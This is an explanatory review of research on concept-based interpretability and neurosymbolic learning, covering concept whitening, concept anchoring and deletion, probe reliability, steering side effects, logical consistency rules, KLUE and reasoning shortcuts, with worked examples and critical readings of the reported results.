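In the second layer, the same three concepts scored only 0.82, 0.69 and 0.76. The pictures with the highest values on that layer's "airplane" axis mostly showed white or grey objects on a blue background, and the "bed" axis responded to warm colours. One photograph of a blue bed ranked higher for airplane than for bed in the early layers, and the order reversed in later ones. An early layer cannot compute anything as complex as "airplane", so the axis represents the closest feature the layer can compute. An axis therefore may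 not measure the concept the researchers named it after.

A pure axis may also have little effect on the answer. Chen and colleagues tested this by shuffling one axis's values among the test images and measuring how much the loss rose. Shuffling the "airplane" axis harmed recognition of airfields but not bedrooms, as one would hope. They repeated the test in a network that classified skin lesions as malignant or benign. Shuffling the axis for patients under 20 made almost no difference, while the axis for lesions of at least 10 mm mattered more than roughly three quarters of the 512 axes. The most important axis had no assigned concept but seemed to respond to the borders of lesions, which doctors also consider important. This suggests that the researchers had left out a relevant concept.

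Whitening also removes all correlation between axes, although the concepts they represent are often correlated. Chen and colleagues point out that airplanes and sky usually appear together, and suggest allowing correlation within groups of related axes. The conflict is sharper for a rule such as "every dog is an animal". Accurate readings for dog and animal would be correlated, so two whitened axes cannot both be accurate.

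### Anchoring a few concepts

Whitening constrains every axis in a layer, including those without a concept. Fraser and Wielopolski (2025), in *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations*, instead fix the positions of only a few concepts and let training arrange the rest. They reason that only a small share of what a large model represents bears on safety, so fixing those few concepts should not interfere much with the rest of what it learns.

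They tested the idea on colours. Their network is an autoencoder, which encodes a colour, given as amounts of red, green and blue, as four or five hidden numbers and is trained to reproduce the colour from them. The network rescales the hidden numbers to form a vector of length 1, so each colour corresponds to a direction. The training loss is the error in the reproduced colour plus a weighted sum of some of the terms below, where z is a colour's hidden vector and v is the direction chosen for red.

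| Term | Formula | Applies to | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separation | average of (zᵢ · zⱼ)¹⁰⁰ | all pairs of colours in a batch | spreads colours out |
| Anchor | 1 − z · v | colours labelled "red" | draws them towards v |
| Subspace | sum of squares of the values outside chosen dimensions | colours labelled "vibrant" | keeps strong colours in one plane |
| Repulsion from a dimension | sum of squares of the values in that dimension | all colours | clears the dimension |
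| Repulsion from a direction u | max(0, z · u) | all colours | clears the space around u |

Because the separation term raises cosine similarity to a high power, it acts almost entirely on colours whose directions are very similar. Two colours with a cosine similarity of 0.99 add about 0.37 to the sum, while two with a similarity of 0.9 add less than 0.0001. The anchor loss instead falls linearly as cosine similarity rises. Red's direction is (1, 0, 0, 0), so a colour labelled red at (0.6, 0.8, 0, 0) has an anchor loss of 1 − 0.6 = 0.4, and the loss reaches zero only when the two directions coincide.

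The labels were few and unreliable. Pure red received the label "red" only 8% of the time, and other colours received it less often the further they were from red. About 83 of the 96,064 training examples had the label, or 0.09%. But the training set contained only 512 colours, each drawn about 190 times. Pure red would therefore have received its label about 15 times, and most of the other labels would have gone to colours close to it. A language model's training data would be far more varied, so the same percentage of labels might not be enough.

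All 60 training runs produced the intended arrangement. In the runs that also kept vibrant colours in a plane, the hues formed a colour wheel, although only red had a fixed position. Fraser and Wielopolski changed the weights during training, adjusting the schedule by hand as they watched the arrangement develop, and could not find fixed weights that worked well.

### Deleting red

A concept can be removed without searching for it if its position is known. Fraser and Wielopolski tried two ways of removing red. Suppression subtracts the red component from the hidden vector each time the network runs, but only for colours that point towards red. Deletion permanently sets all the weights into and out of the red dimension to zero.

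The table shows how much each method increased the squared error, averaged over the amounts of red, green and blue. A network that reproduced red as medium grey would have an error of 0.25, and one that replaced red with a random colour would have an average error of 0.33.

| Colour | Suppression, anchor only | Deletion, anchor only | Deletion, anchor and repulsion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.34 |
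| Cyan | 0.00 | 0.34 | 0.00 |
| Lime, purple, black, grey, white | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Suppression turned red into dark grey and left the other colours intact. Deletion in the same network damaged cyan as badly as red. Cyan, red's opposite on the colour wheel, had ended up at the negative end of the red dimension. For the last column, the researchers trained a slightly larger network with repulsion terms that pushed all colours out of the red dimension and away from the direction opposite to red, while the anchor pulled red back in. In that network, deletion removed only red.

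These figures come from the most selective of the 60 runs in each experiment. To show how typical they are, Fraser and Wielopolski measured how closely the damage to each colour followed its similarity to red, with 1 as a perfect match. Suppression averaged 0.95, with a standard deviation of 0.02. Deletion with repulsion averaged 0.86, with a standard deviation of 0.15, so some runs were much less selective than the one in the table. Deletion may also leave colours that relied on the missing dimension with unusually small hidden values before the network rescales them, and an attacker might infer from these what had been deleted.

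Applying the method to language models is still conjecture. Fraser and Wielopolski suggest labelling whole passages of text by their source or with an automatic classifier, then applying a weak anchor to every token (word or word fragment) in those passages. They don't know which layers to anchor. In a transformer, the usual design for language models, each layer adds its output to a running total that later layers receive, so information about a concept might bypass the anchored direction. Many anchors might also interfere with one another. Fraser and Wielopolski propose trying the method next on models the size of GPT-2, which is very small by present standards.

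### Concept leakage

A concept reading leaks when it contains information about the task beyond the concept it is labelled with. Suppose a network's readings for "striped" are about 0.95 for zebras and 0.85 for tigers. Both readings correctly indicate stripes, but a later layer can tell the animals apart by checking whether the reading is above 0.9. If it does, explaining the network's answer of "zebra" by saying the animal is striped omits the difference in readings that decided the answer.

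Here the information leaks through the concept itself, rather than bypassing the labelled concepts as it can in a bottleneck. A knowledge penalty would probably not remove this leak, since any rule about stripes would give almost the same penalty for 0.95 and 0.85. Rounding both readings to 1 would remove it, but would also discard any information about how sure the network was.

The first dimension of the colour network was labelled "red", but the network also used it to reproduce cyan, so deleting it damaged both colours. A probe for red would not have revealed this, because cyan's values on that dimension were strongly negative and so especially easy to distinguish from red's. The researchers found the overlap only by removing the dimension and measuring the effect on every colour. In the selected network, the repulsion terms removed this overlap.

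### What probe accuracy can hide

Researchers most often judge a concept vector by how accurately its probe classifies new examples. They can check this accuracy with a control task, training the same kind of probe on labels unrelated to the concept. For text, they might give each word a random label that stays the same wherever the word appears. If the probe does nearly as well on these labels, its accuracy on the concept mostly reflects its capacity to memorise and gives little evidence about the network.

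A control task does not detect a probe that has learned something real but different from the concept. Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, designed a test for this, using ResNet50 and 148 kinds of object, such as cars, dogs and buildings. For each kind, they trained an ordinary probe on 50 images with the object and 50 without. They then collected 50 images without the object that the probe had classified as containing it. They used these as the positive examples for a new probe, which never received a picture of the object.

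On balanced test sets, where guessing gives 50%, the ordinary probes averaged 81% and the probes trained on mistakes averaged 74%. The two vectors for the same object had an average cosine similarity of 0.62, compared with 0.44 between the vectors for "sink" and "toilet", objects that often appear in the same rooms. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues also generated images to match the "car" vector, and these contained road and vegetation as well as parts of cars.

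The similarity of 0.62 probably overstates the problem. The mistakes were selected using the ordinary probe, so they already lay on the positive side of its boundary, and a probe trained on them would tend to point the same way. Some mistakes may also share features with the object, as a lorry shares wheels with a car. But the 74% still shows that a probe can be fairly accurate without training on any examples of its concept.

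A more direct test is to cut each object out of its picture and place it in front of a random scene that does not contain that kind of object. Another measure is how much of the evidence for the concept comes from the part of the image containing the object. The table compares ordinary probes with probes trained to match the object's outline, and with versions of both that use the same weights everywhere in the image.

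| Probe | Accuracy, original images | Accuracy, random backgrounds | Evidence from the object's region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 82.9% | 55.1% | 16.1% |
| Ordinary, same weights everywhere | 84.8% | 57.1% | 18.6% |
| Outline | 63.3% | 59.0% | 23.1% |
| Outline, same weights everywhere | 72.8% | 60.7% | 22.5% |

With random backgrounds, the ordinary probe was barely better than guessing. The outline probe was much less accurate on the original images but lost far less accuracy when the background changed. The probe that scored best on the original images was therefore not the one that best followed the object, and none of the probes did well. Part of the drop may come from the network rather than the probes, because an unusual image, such as a horse pasted into a kitchen, could disturb the activations themselves. The percentages for the object's region also need some caution, because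 each location in a late layer combines information from a large part of the image, and evidence from outside the outline may still concern the object.

A misaligned vector does more harm when it becomes a training target, as in the medical-imaging method that aligns layers with clinical concepts. Training would strengthen whatever the vector had captured, including the background.

### Changing a direction and measuring the effects

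An intervention tests whether the network uses a direction to produce its answers. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues calculated how moving the activations slightly along the "dog" vector would change the probability of each of ResNet50's 1,000 output classes. The probability of a dog breed rose about 70% of the time, while for most other classes it rose about half the time, as it would for an irrelevant direction. Even these imperfect vectors therefore captured something about dogs that the network used. In several late layers, however, the vector had no clear effect on dog breeds. Because probes generally become more accurate in later layers, a researcher who chose a layer by probe accuracy could end up with one of these.

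This test does not show whether the direction affects other concepts too. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) examined this in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, using two language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. They generated more than 380,000 sentences from a grammar and labelled each for voice (active or passive), tense (present or past), sentiment (three values) and domain (four values, including news and science). Because they controlled the grammar, they could choose how often values of two concepts, such as positive sentiment and science, occurred together.

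They searched for the concepts with probes and with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder rewrites a layer's activations as a much longer list of numbers, called features, most of which are zero for any given text. Researchers train it without concept labels and hope that each feature will stand for one concept. The probes' outputs matched the true labels better than any single feature did, unless the correlation between the two concepts was above 0.9.

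The features still looked well separated. Most were informative about only one concept. Each concept was spread over several features, however, and a classifier generally needed about ten of them to perform at its best. Mueller and colleagues therefore expected that changing a feature might not affect its own concept, but would seldom affect the others.

To test this, they took the feature that best matched each concept value, set it to five times its highest normal level, and used probes on the model's final layer to measure the change in every concept. They defined the selectivity of a feature as:

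selectivity = change in the intended concept / sum of the changes in all unrelated concepts

Changes in either direction count, so increases and decreases do not cancel. The average selectivity ranged from 0.25 to 0.84 across the two models, three types of sparse autoencoder, and weak and strong correlations between concepts. In every case, the unintended changes typically added up to more than the intended one. But that total covers seven to nine other concept values, so for a feature with a selectivity of 0.29, each unintended change would average between two fifths and half of the intended one. Setting a feature to five times its highest normal level is also a drastic intervention, and a smaller increase might have fewer side effects.

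When Mueller and colleagues changed two features at once, the effect was almost exactly the sum of the separate effects, which predicted it with an R² of at least 0.98. Interference between features therefore does not explain the result, and each feature still changed several concepts by itself. The researchers conclude that features can occupy separate parts of the hidden space without having separate effects on the output.

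The same doubt applies to concept whitening, because right angles between the axes do not determine what later layers compute from them. Chen and colleagues' shuffling test partly answers this doubt, since shuffling the "airplane" axis did not affect the classification of bedrooms, but it measured the effect only on kinds of place, not on the other concepts. Fraser and Wielopolski checked that removing red left a range of other colours intact, but only in a network with a handful of hidden dimensions.

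How independent two concepts' directions should be depends on how the concepts are related. Tense has no necessary connection with sentiment, so a direction for past tense should not also make a sentence more negative. A direction for "dog" should raise the reading for "animal", and if it doesn't, the network has separated the two concepts too much. The tester therefore has to know beforehand which side effects are correct.

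## Logical rules between concepts in image networks

A logical rule can specify in advance which side effects of changing one concept's reading are correct. If nothing can be both larger and smaller than the same thing, raising the reading for "larger" should lower the reading for "smaller". Such rules can be used to test a network's hidden values or to help train the network.

### Consistency and coherence

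Strömfelt, Dickens and colleagues (2022), in *Formalizing Consistency and Coherence of Representation Learning*, used order as their main example. Their network encodes an image of a handwritten digit as ten hidden numbers. It then compares two images using five relations: greater, equal, less, successor and predecessor. A separate small function for each relation, called a relation-decoder, takes the hidden numbers for both images and returns a belief between 0 and 1 that the relation holds.

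The rules of order connect these beliefs. A digit that is greater than another is neither equal to it nor less than it, and if a is greater than b and b is greater than c, then a is greater than c. Suppose that for one pair of images the decoders return probabilities of 0.9 for "greater", 0.2 for "equal" and 0.1 for "less". Exactly one of the three should be true. The probability that only "greater" is true is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.648. The same calculation gives 0.018 for "equal" and 0.008 for "less", so the rule holds with a probability of 0.674.

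This is the sum behind the semantic loss, but Strömfelt and colleagues apply it to a whole set of images at once. They consider every way of marking each relation true or false for every pair, and call the total probability of the markings that break no rule the model weight. Their definitions are:

- A network is ε-consistent with a set of rules if 1 minus the model weight is at most ε, a small number.
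- Two sets of images that share the same decoders are ε-coherent if the network is ε-consistent on both.

Neither definition requires the beliefs to be true. A network that reversed every comparison, so that it classified 3 as greater than 5, would satisfy all the rules. So would a network that put the digits in any other fixed order, because only the labels connect "greater" with size.

The model weight is also impractical to compute, because even ten images and five relations allow 2⁵⁰⁰ markings. The researchers instead measured the average negative logarithm of the probability that a randomly chosen instance of a rule holds. This loss is 0.39 for the pair above and would be zero for perfect consistency.

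To find out whether coherence matters in practice, they trained an encoder and the five decoders on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, with labels for all five relations. They then trained a new encoder on computer-generated pictures of block stacks. Each stack had one red block, and the relations now compared the heights of the red blocks. They kept the decoders fixed and provided labels only for "successor", which meant that one red block was exactly one place higher than the other. These labels logically determine the other four relations, so they tested whether the decoders trained on digits would get those four right for blocks.

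The researchers compared five decoder designs, each at four strengths of a training term that encourages the hidden numbers to represent separate factors. Accuracy on digits predicted accuracy on blocks poorly. Consistency was often a better predictor, depending on where they measured it. The table shows the rank correlation between the consistency loss on the digit side and accuracy on the four unlabelled block relations. A value of −1 means lower loss always went with higher accuracy.

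| Hidden values tested | Rules linking the relations | Transitivity | Asymmetry | Reflexivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Those of real digit images | 0.25 | −0.45 | −0.47 | 0.23 |
| Random points in the same region | −0.77 | −0.75 | −0.71 | −0.42 |
| Random points outside that region | −0.60 | −0.66 | −0.61 | −0.49 |

A decoder can therefore satisfy the rules on every image it has processed but violate them at nearby hidden values. The block pictures probably revealed these violations because the new encoder mapped them to hidden values that no digit had occupied. Random points are easy to generate and need no labels, so it is easy to test the rules on them before using a network on new data.

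Strömfelt and colleagues trained all of these networks on relation labels, not on the rules, and measured consistency afterwards, so the result does not show that training on rules improves transfer. Most of the variation in consistency came from the decoder's design, and the best design, their own Dynamic Comparator, had knowledge of order built in.

The Dynamic Comparator uses only the difference between two images' hidden numbers. It can respond to differences above some threshold, which suits "greater", or close to a particular value, which suits "equal" and "successor". Suppose one hidden number runs from 0 to 9 for the digits and from 20 to 29 for the blocks. The differences are the same, so the comparator still works. An ordinary network trained on values from 0 to 9 would not necessarily give correct answers at 25.

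Summed over the four groups of rules, the Dynamic Comparator's loss was 0.53 on whichever set of images gave the higher loss. The next best design, an ordinary four-layer network, had 1.71, and the worst had 12.12. For the rules linking the relations, the Dynamic Comparator's loss was 0.29, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 75% that a rule holds, so even this design was some way from full consistency. The Dynamic Comparator's subtraction, like the lake model's density increments, is a structural constraint that training cannot undo. It suits ordered relations, and Strömfelt and colleagues leave other properties, such as rotation and shape, to later work.

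### Querying a trained network and revising it

The relation-decoders were part of the network from the start. Most image networks have none, so a user who wants to apply a rule has to find the concepts first. *Neural-Symbolic Integration for Interactive Learning and Conceptual Grounding* (2021) proposed finding them by querying the network in formal logic. Wagner and d'Avila Garcez, in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to AI Alignment*, give a worked example in which the user can also change the network's answer.

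The method uses Logic Tensor Networks, a framework for training neural networks on logical formulas. Each predicate, such as "is striped", is a function that returns a fuzzy truth value, and "for every image" becomes a kind of average over the available images. Training adjusts the parameters to make the chosen formulas as true as possible. In this example, "zebra" is one of the network's ordinary outputs, while "striped" and "horse-like" are probes on a hidden layer.

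The network was GoogLeNet, an image classifier from 2015. For each concept, Wagner and d'Avila Garcez trained a linear probe on 150 pictures that showed it and 150 that did not. They then queried the network with a formula:

horse-like(x) and striped(x) → zebra(x)

The rule that a striped, horse-like animal is a zebra had a truth value of 0.98 over 3,000 ImageNet pictures, and the paper concludes that the network calls any such animal a zebra. However, the rule counts as true for every picture without a striped, horse-like animal, and the paper does not report how many of the 3,000 pictures show one. If only a few do, the truth value would be close to 1 whatever the network called those animals.

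A single picture gave clearer evidence. The quagga was an animal with a brown striped coat, now extinct. For a picture of one, the probes detected both stripes and a horse-like animal, and the network answered "zebra". Zoologists generally count the quagga as a subspecies of the plains zebra, so this was hardly a mistake, but the example supposes a user who wants zebras to be black and white only. The user adds two probes, "black and white" and "colourful", which exclude each other, and a new rule:

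horse-like(x) and striped(x) and not black-and-white(x) → not zebra(x)

Five iterations of training on this rule raised its truth value from 0.09 to 0.94. The network's "zebra" value for the quagga was then 0.08. The user can query the network again, then keep the revision or add more rules. The program saves the parameters from each round.

After training, "horse-like and striped" still had a truth value of 0.97 for the quagga picture, so training did not satisfy the rule by making its premise false, for example by no longer detecting the stripes. This is encouraging, but the framework allows training to adjust the probes as well as the network, and a probe that changes during training is weaker evidence about what the network represents.

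GoogLeNet could also easily satisfy the rule by no longer calling anything a zebra. Wagner and d'Avila Garcez report neither its overall accuracy after the revision nor its answers for ordinary zebras, so we can't tell whether this happened. It is also unclear how much the content of the rule mattered, because a few training steps on the quagga picture with the label "not a zebra" might have changed the answer for that picture just as well. Unlike such training, a rule about colour should carry over to other brown striped animals, but the paper reports no test on any.

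The query and the revision both depend on the probes detecting the concepts the user thinks they detect. An anonymous reviewer for the journal *Neurosymbolic Artificial Intelligence* called this the paper's big issue. A concept may leak, or the network may have found a reasoning shortcut, satisfying the rules with the wrong concepts, and then the user's rule would not have its intended effect. Wagner and d'Avila Garcez acknowledge the problem of shortcuts in the published version of *A neurosymbolic approach to AI alignment*, and suggest that comparing the truth values of rules with the learned concepts should reduce it. High truth values alone don't rule out a shortcut, because a shortcut satisfies the rules by definition. Showing the user individual pictures with their concept readings, as with the quagga, seems more likely to reveal a shortcut.

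The paper also summarises earlier experiments that applied the framework to fairness, using rules that required men and women in the same risk class to receive the same prediction. On data about income, credit risk and repeat offending, the networks met fairness criteria without losing accuracy. Those rules constrained only the outputs, so the results are not evidence about hidden concepts.

### Random rules over unnamed concepts

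For most image tasks, nobody knows which rules would help. *Learning to Reason* (Srinivas, Niemeijer and Köster, 2026) therefore lets the network find its own concepts. Its method, KLUE, starts with an ordinary network that estimates the probability of each class in an image, such as "dog" or "bus". It adds a second output layer, which typically has 100 outputs, one for each concept. The concepts have no names or labels.

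Before training, a program draws positive rules at random, such as "concept 4 and concept 17 imply dog". For each one, it adds a negative rule for every other class, such as "concept 4 and concept 17 imply not bus". In the main experiments, each class has five positive rules, each with two to four concepts. With the 20 classes of the PASCAL-VOC photographs, each class also has 95 negative rules.

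These random rules contain no knowledge about dogs. Srinivas and colleagues expect the knowledge to come from training, which must give the concepts meanings that make the rules useful. They describe this as discovering knowledge, and it reverses the usual method, in which people supply rules for concepts that already have a meaning.

The rules act in an extra layer that adjusts the class scores. It is easiest to follow with a single positive rule and a single negative rule for "dog". Let p be the probability of "dog" before the adjustment, a the truth value of the concept combination that implies "dog", and b the truth value of a combination that implies "not dog". In the first of the two versions of KLUE, the layer computes:

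truth of the positive rule = 1 − a × (1 − p)

truth of the negative rule = 1 − b × p

adjustment = positive − negative = b × p − a × (1 − p)

new score = old score + 5 × adjustment

A standard function then turns the new score back into a probability. When there are several rules of each kind, the layer first takes a weighted average within each group.

The formula has the odd consequence that evidence for a dog lowers the score for "dog". If the network finds the concepts that imply "dog" and none that count against it, then a = 1 and b = 0, and the adjustment is −(1 − p). This is again because a rule with a false premise counts as true, so finding the concepts can only make the positive rule less true. Training can compensate, because the concepts have no fixed meaning and a low reading can come to stand for a dog. The first version also replaces "and" with a learned function, which need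 not behave like "and". But then the written rule no longer describes what the layer computes.

Most of the training signal comes from the usual classification loss, applied to the adjusted probabilities. Two further terms push the concepts' weight vectors towards right angles with one another and with the classes' weight vectors, so that a concept cannot just copy "dog". An optional term adds the reverse rules, such as "dog implies concept 4 and concept 17". With 100 concepts and 20 classes, each concept appears in about three positive rules, usually for different classes. If those classes are dog, bus and potted plant, the reverse rules push the concept to respond to all three. The concept then resembles one digit in a random code for the classes more than a visual property the three share.

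### What KLUE improves

Srinivas and colleagues tested KLUE on a convolutional network (WideResNet-101) and a small transformer (Swin). They compared it with the same networks without rules, and with Logic Tensor Networks trained on rules that a program had extracted from statistical associations between classes. The table gives mean average precision, a score out of 100 that is higher the better a network separates images with a class from images without it. The KLUE and extracted-rule results for the first two datasets use the first version of the fuzzy operators. COCO is a larger collection of photographs with 80 classes. For the last two rows, the researchers trained on PASCAL-VOC and tested on the classes it shares with COCO.

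| Data | Network | No rules | Extracted rules | KLUE | KLUE with reverse rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PASCAL-VOC | WideResNet-101 | 87.7 | 88.7 | 89.2 | 91.3 |
| PASCAL-VOC | Swin | 91.3 | 91.0 | 92.3 | 92.4 |
| COCO | WideResNet-101 | 72.0 | 41.1 | 74.1 | 80.8 |
| COCO | Swin | 82.2 | 80.5 | 82.8 | 82.7 |
| PASCAL-VOC to COCO | WideResNet-101 | 64.3 | 63.5 | 68.3 | 74.4 |
| PASCAL-VOC to COCO | Swin | 72.5 | 71.6 | 72.4 | 72.4 |

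WideResNet-101 improved a great deal, especially with the reverse rules and most of all under the distribution shift. Swin gained about one point or less on each dataset and nothing under the shift. On COCO, Swin without rules still did better than WideResNet-101 with KLUE. The extracted rules seldom helped, although they were the only ones with any factual content. The sharp drop to 41.1 on COCO with these rules looks more like a training failure than an effect of the rules, since Swin lost less than two points with the same kind of rules.

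The researchers used ChestMNIST, the part of the MedMNIST collection in which a network has to detect 14 findings in chest X-rays. After they tuned the settings for each method, mean average precision was 23.0 without rules and 24.2 with the best version of KLUE. Tuning also raised the PASCAL-VOC score without rules to 89.7, compared with 92.6 for KLUE, so better settings alone could produce part of the gain in the table.

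KLUE appeared particularly strong on difficult images. It scored 90.0 on the 10% of PASCAL-VOC test images about which the network without rules was least certain, while that network scored 79.8. But this selection favours KLUE, because the images were chosen for being hard for the other network. A fairer comparison would also include the images about which KLUE was least certain.

### Whether the discovered concepts do anything

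The program draws the rules at random, so their content cannot explain the gains. The concepts might explain them if they came to mean something useful and then corrected the network's answers. Srinivas and colleagues list probabilities before and after the adjustment for 20 combinations of photograph and class from six photographs, both with and without the reverse rules. In all 40 cases, a probability above 0.5 rose or was already about 1, and a probability below 0.5 fell. As a result, the adjustment made the network more confident that a motorbike, a person and a potted plant were absent from pictures that contained them.

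The formula gives this pattern if both premises are always fully true. With a = b = 1, the adjustment is 2p − 1, which is positive when p is above 0.5 and negative when it is below. The researchers tuned the multiplier for these networks, so it need not be 5. With a multiplier of 11, the simplified formula reproduces all 20 values for the network with reverse rules to within about 0.03. For example, it turns 0.59 into 0.91 and 0.35 into 0.02, as in the paper.

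An adjustment like this depends only on the class's own probability, not on the concepts. The concept readings could still vary from image to image, because the learned replacement for "and" can return nearly 1 whatever its inputs. Six photographs chosen by the researchers are not enough to establish that the layer always works this way, but another of their results is consistent with this. When they varied the number of concepts from 10 to 160, mean average precision stayed between 92.1 and 92.5. They suggest that many of the concepts are redundant in meaning.

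If the layer does work this way, most of the benefit must arise during training. Raising high probabilities and lowering low ones doesn't change how a class's scores rank the images. Yet KLUE with reverse rules also improved the area under the ROC curve, which depends only on this ranking. For WideResNet-101, the area rose from 96.8 to 97.9 on COCO and from 92.4 to 94.3 under the shift. The second output layer and the extra loss terms may simply have led the network to learn better features. On ChestMNIST, the network without rules began to do worse on held-out images after about five passes through the data, while KLUE stayed much more stable, as one would expect from a general regulariser.

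Srinivas and colleagues don't report either of two experiments that could separate these explanations. The first is to train a network with the second output layer and its loss terms but without the rule layer. The second is to switch off the adjustment in a trained KLUE network and measure how much performance drops, which requires no new training.

The evidence for what the concepts mean is a set of heat maps showing where in an image each concept responds. A few concepts responded in the same way to similar images and differently to an unrelated one. A heat map can suggest that a concept is related to a dog's head, but not whether it stands for ears, fur or simply dogs. Concept recovery can't be measured here either, because there are no true concepts to compare the readings with. A person could study the images with the highest readings for a concept, give it a name, and use the name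 to predict its readings on new images. If those predictions failed, either the name would be wrong or the concept would have no meaning that a person could state.

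## Traffic rules and digit sums: when rules leave the concepts undetermined

KLUE used randomly drawn rules and unnamed concepts. But a network can also learn the wrong concepts when the concepts are named and every rule is true, if the training data has labels for the task but not for the concepts. Several interpretations of the concepts may then lead to the right answers.

Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, illustrate this with a self-driving car. Its network estimates whether a picture of the road contains a red light, a green light or a pedestrian, and a fixed rule makes the car stop for a red light or a pedestrian. The training labels record only whether the car should stop. If the network classifies every pedestrian as a red light, the car will still stop whenever it should. But if engineers reused the network in an ambulance,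 which may cross red lights in an emergency, the ambulance would then drive on when there are people in the road.

A reasoning shortcut is a set of concept readings that fits the training labels as well as possible but doesn't match the true concepts. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025) points out that shortcuts harm explanations ("I stopped for a red light", when there was only a pedestrian) and any new task that reuses the concepts.

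### Three ways to read five digits

*BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of their Reasoning Shortcuts* (Marconato, Bortolotti and colleagues, 2024) includes a puzzle small enough to list every shortcut. A network receives pictures of two handwritten digits from 0 to 4 and reads each picture separately. It learns only from the digits' sum, and the training pairs are (0,0), (0,1), (2,3) and (2,4).

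The sum 0 + 0 = 0 forces the network to read 0 correctly, and 0 + 1 = 1 then does the same for 1. If it reads 2 as a, it must read 3 as 5 − a and 4 as 6 − a to get the other sums right. No reading can exceed 4, so a must be 2, 3 or 4, of which only 2 is correct.

| Pair shown | True sum | Correct reading | 2, 3, 4 read as 3, 2, 3 | 2, 3, 4 read as 4, 1, 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2,3) | 5 | 2 + 3 = 5 | 3 + 2 = 5 | 4 + 1 = 5 |
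| (2,4) | 6 | 2 + 4 = 6 | 3 + 3 = 6 | 4 + 2 = 6 |
| (3,4), not in training | 7 | 3 + 4 = 7 | 2 + 3 = 5 | 1 + 2 = 3 |

Eighteen pairs, counting both orders, never occur in training, and either misreading gives the wrong sum for all of them except (1,1). More pictures of the same four pairs would not help, but adding a single new sum such as 2 + 2 = 4 would, because a would then have to be 2.

A rule about the concepts can also resolve the ambiguity. Suppose every training pair has the smaller digit first, and the network's designer adds the rule that the first digit is not larger than the second. Reading (2,3) as (3,2) or (4,1) breaks this rule, so the rule excludes both misreadings. A rule that each picture shows exactly one digit would also be true but would exclude neither.

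### Counting the shortcuts

Marconato and colleagues prove a general version of this count. They assume that each input has definite true concepts, which determine the label. If the concepts the network reports depend only on the true concepts, and not on details such as handwriting, they can be written as a table that lists the reported combination for each true combination. The network fits the training labels perfectly if and only if, for every true combination in the training data, the reported combination gives the same label. The number of perfect solutions is therefore the number of tables that meet this condition, of which one is correct and the rest are shortcuts.

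This proof also holds with unlimited data. If the input is three bits and the label is whether the number of ones is odd, each label matches four of the eight possible combinations. A network that can output any combination for each input therefore has 4⁸ = 65,536 ways to assign combinations to inputs and still get every label right, even if it trains on all eight inputs. But if it reads each bit separately and in the same way, only the correct assignment remains, because flipping all three bits would change the label.

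Marconato and colleagues found the same contrast in practice. They trained networks on the bits, and on the sums of all 100 pairs of digits from 0 to 9, with three methods: DeepProbLog, the semantic loss and Logic Tensor Networks. For each method they kept 30 runs that fitted the labels almost perfectly. All the runs on the bits and between 83% and 100% of the runs on the sums had learned a shortcut. When the networks were made to read each concept separately, none of them learned a shortcut.

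Reading each digit separately was not enough when the training data left out many combinations. Trained on only 16 of the 100 pairs, all three methods scored at least 85 out of 100 on the sums but less than 1 on the digits. In another small arithmetic task, models trained on sums alone scored 0 on the digits, while those trained on both sums and products scored at least 98. Adding products helped determine the digits, as the extra sum does in the puzzle above.

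Researchers still lack a general test for whether a set of rules is enough to determine the concepts. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces shortcuts to symmetries, which are ways of exchanging concepts that leave all the rules satisfied. Neither misreading in the puzzle is a simple exchange, because each gives two digits the same name (2 and 4 both become 3, or 1 and 3 both become 1). *Reasoning Shortcuts and Value Symmetries* (2026) studies when rules determine the concepts, which it describes as the most pressing problem that the symmetry approach left open.

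### Why the network is so sure

A network that can't tell which reading is right should ideally be unsure. For the pair (2,3), it might give equal probability to "2 and 3" and "3 and 2", both of which have the right sum. However, most of these methods use a separate, independent probability for each concept. If each digit is equally likely to be 2 or 3, the network also gives "2 and 2" and "3 and 3" a probability of one quarter each, so the correct sum has a probability of only one half. The network can raise this to one by becoming certain of one reading, even though it has no evidence for it, as *A homotopy-type-theoretic generalization of neurosymbolic inference* (2026) notes in its summary of this problem.

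BEARS, the method of the 2024 paper, trains several networks one after another, each to disagree with the earlier ones about the concepts, and averages their predictions. If one network labels pedestrians as red lights and another labels red lights as pedestrians, the average gives low confidence for both concepts but still gives high confidence for green lights. This shows users which concepts to distrust, but not which predictions are correct.

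### Soft rules inside the loss

Background knowledge can supply the missing evidence. Song and Hoehndorf (2026), in *Soft Ontology Priors over Latent Concept Posteriors for Weakly Supervised Neuro-Symbolic Learning*, keep the independent probabilities and add rules that make some combinations of concepts less likely than others. Each combination receives a weight:

weight = network's probability × exp(−β × sum of λ × violation)

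The violation is 0 when the combination satisfies a rule and at most 1 when it doesn't. λ is the importance of that rule, and β sets the overall strength of the soft rules. A combination that breaks a hard rule has a weight of zero. The method then computes two normalisers. Z_y is the total weight of the combinations that give the correct label y, and Z_all is the total weight of all combinations. The probability of the label is Z_y / Z_all, and the loss is its negative logarithm.

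Their example is the rule that a traffic light is not both red and green. Suppose the network's readings are 0.8 for red and 0.7 for green, β and λ are both 1, and the car must stop if the light is red.

| Red | Green | Network's probability | Weight with soft rule | Weight with hard rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | On | 0.56 | 0.21 | 0 |
| On | Off | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Off | On | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
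| Off | Off | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Z_all | | 1.00 | 0.65 | 0.44 |
| Probability of "stop" | | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.55 |

If "stop" is the correct label, the network can raise its probability from 0.69 to 0.80 by lowering the green reading to zero. If "go" is correct, training raises the green reading, because this reduces the weight of combinations in which red is on. The label therefore affects the green reading, although green does not appear in the stopping rule.

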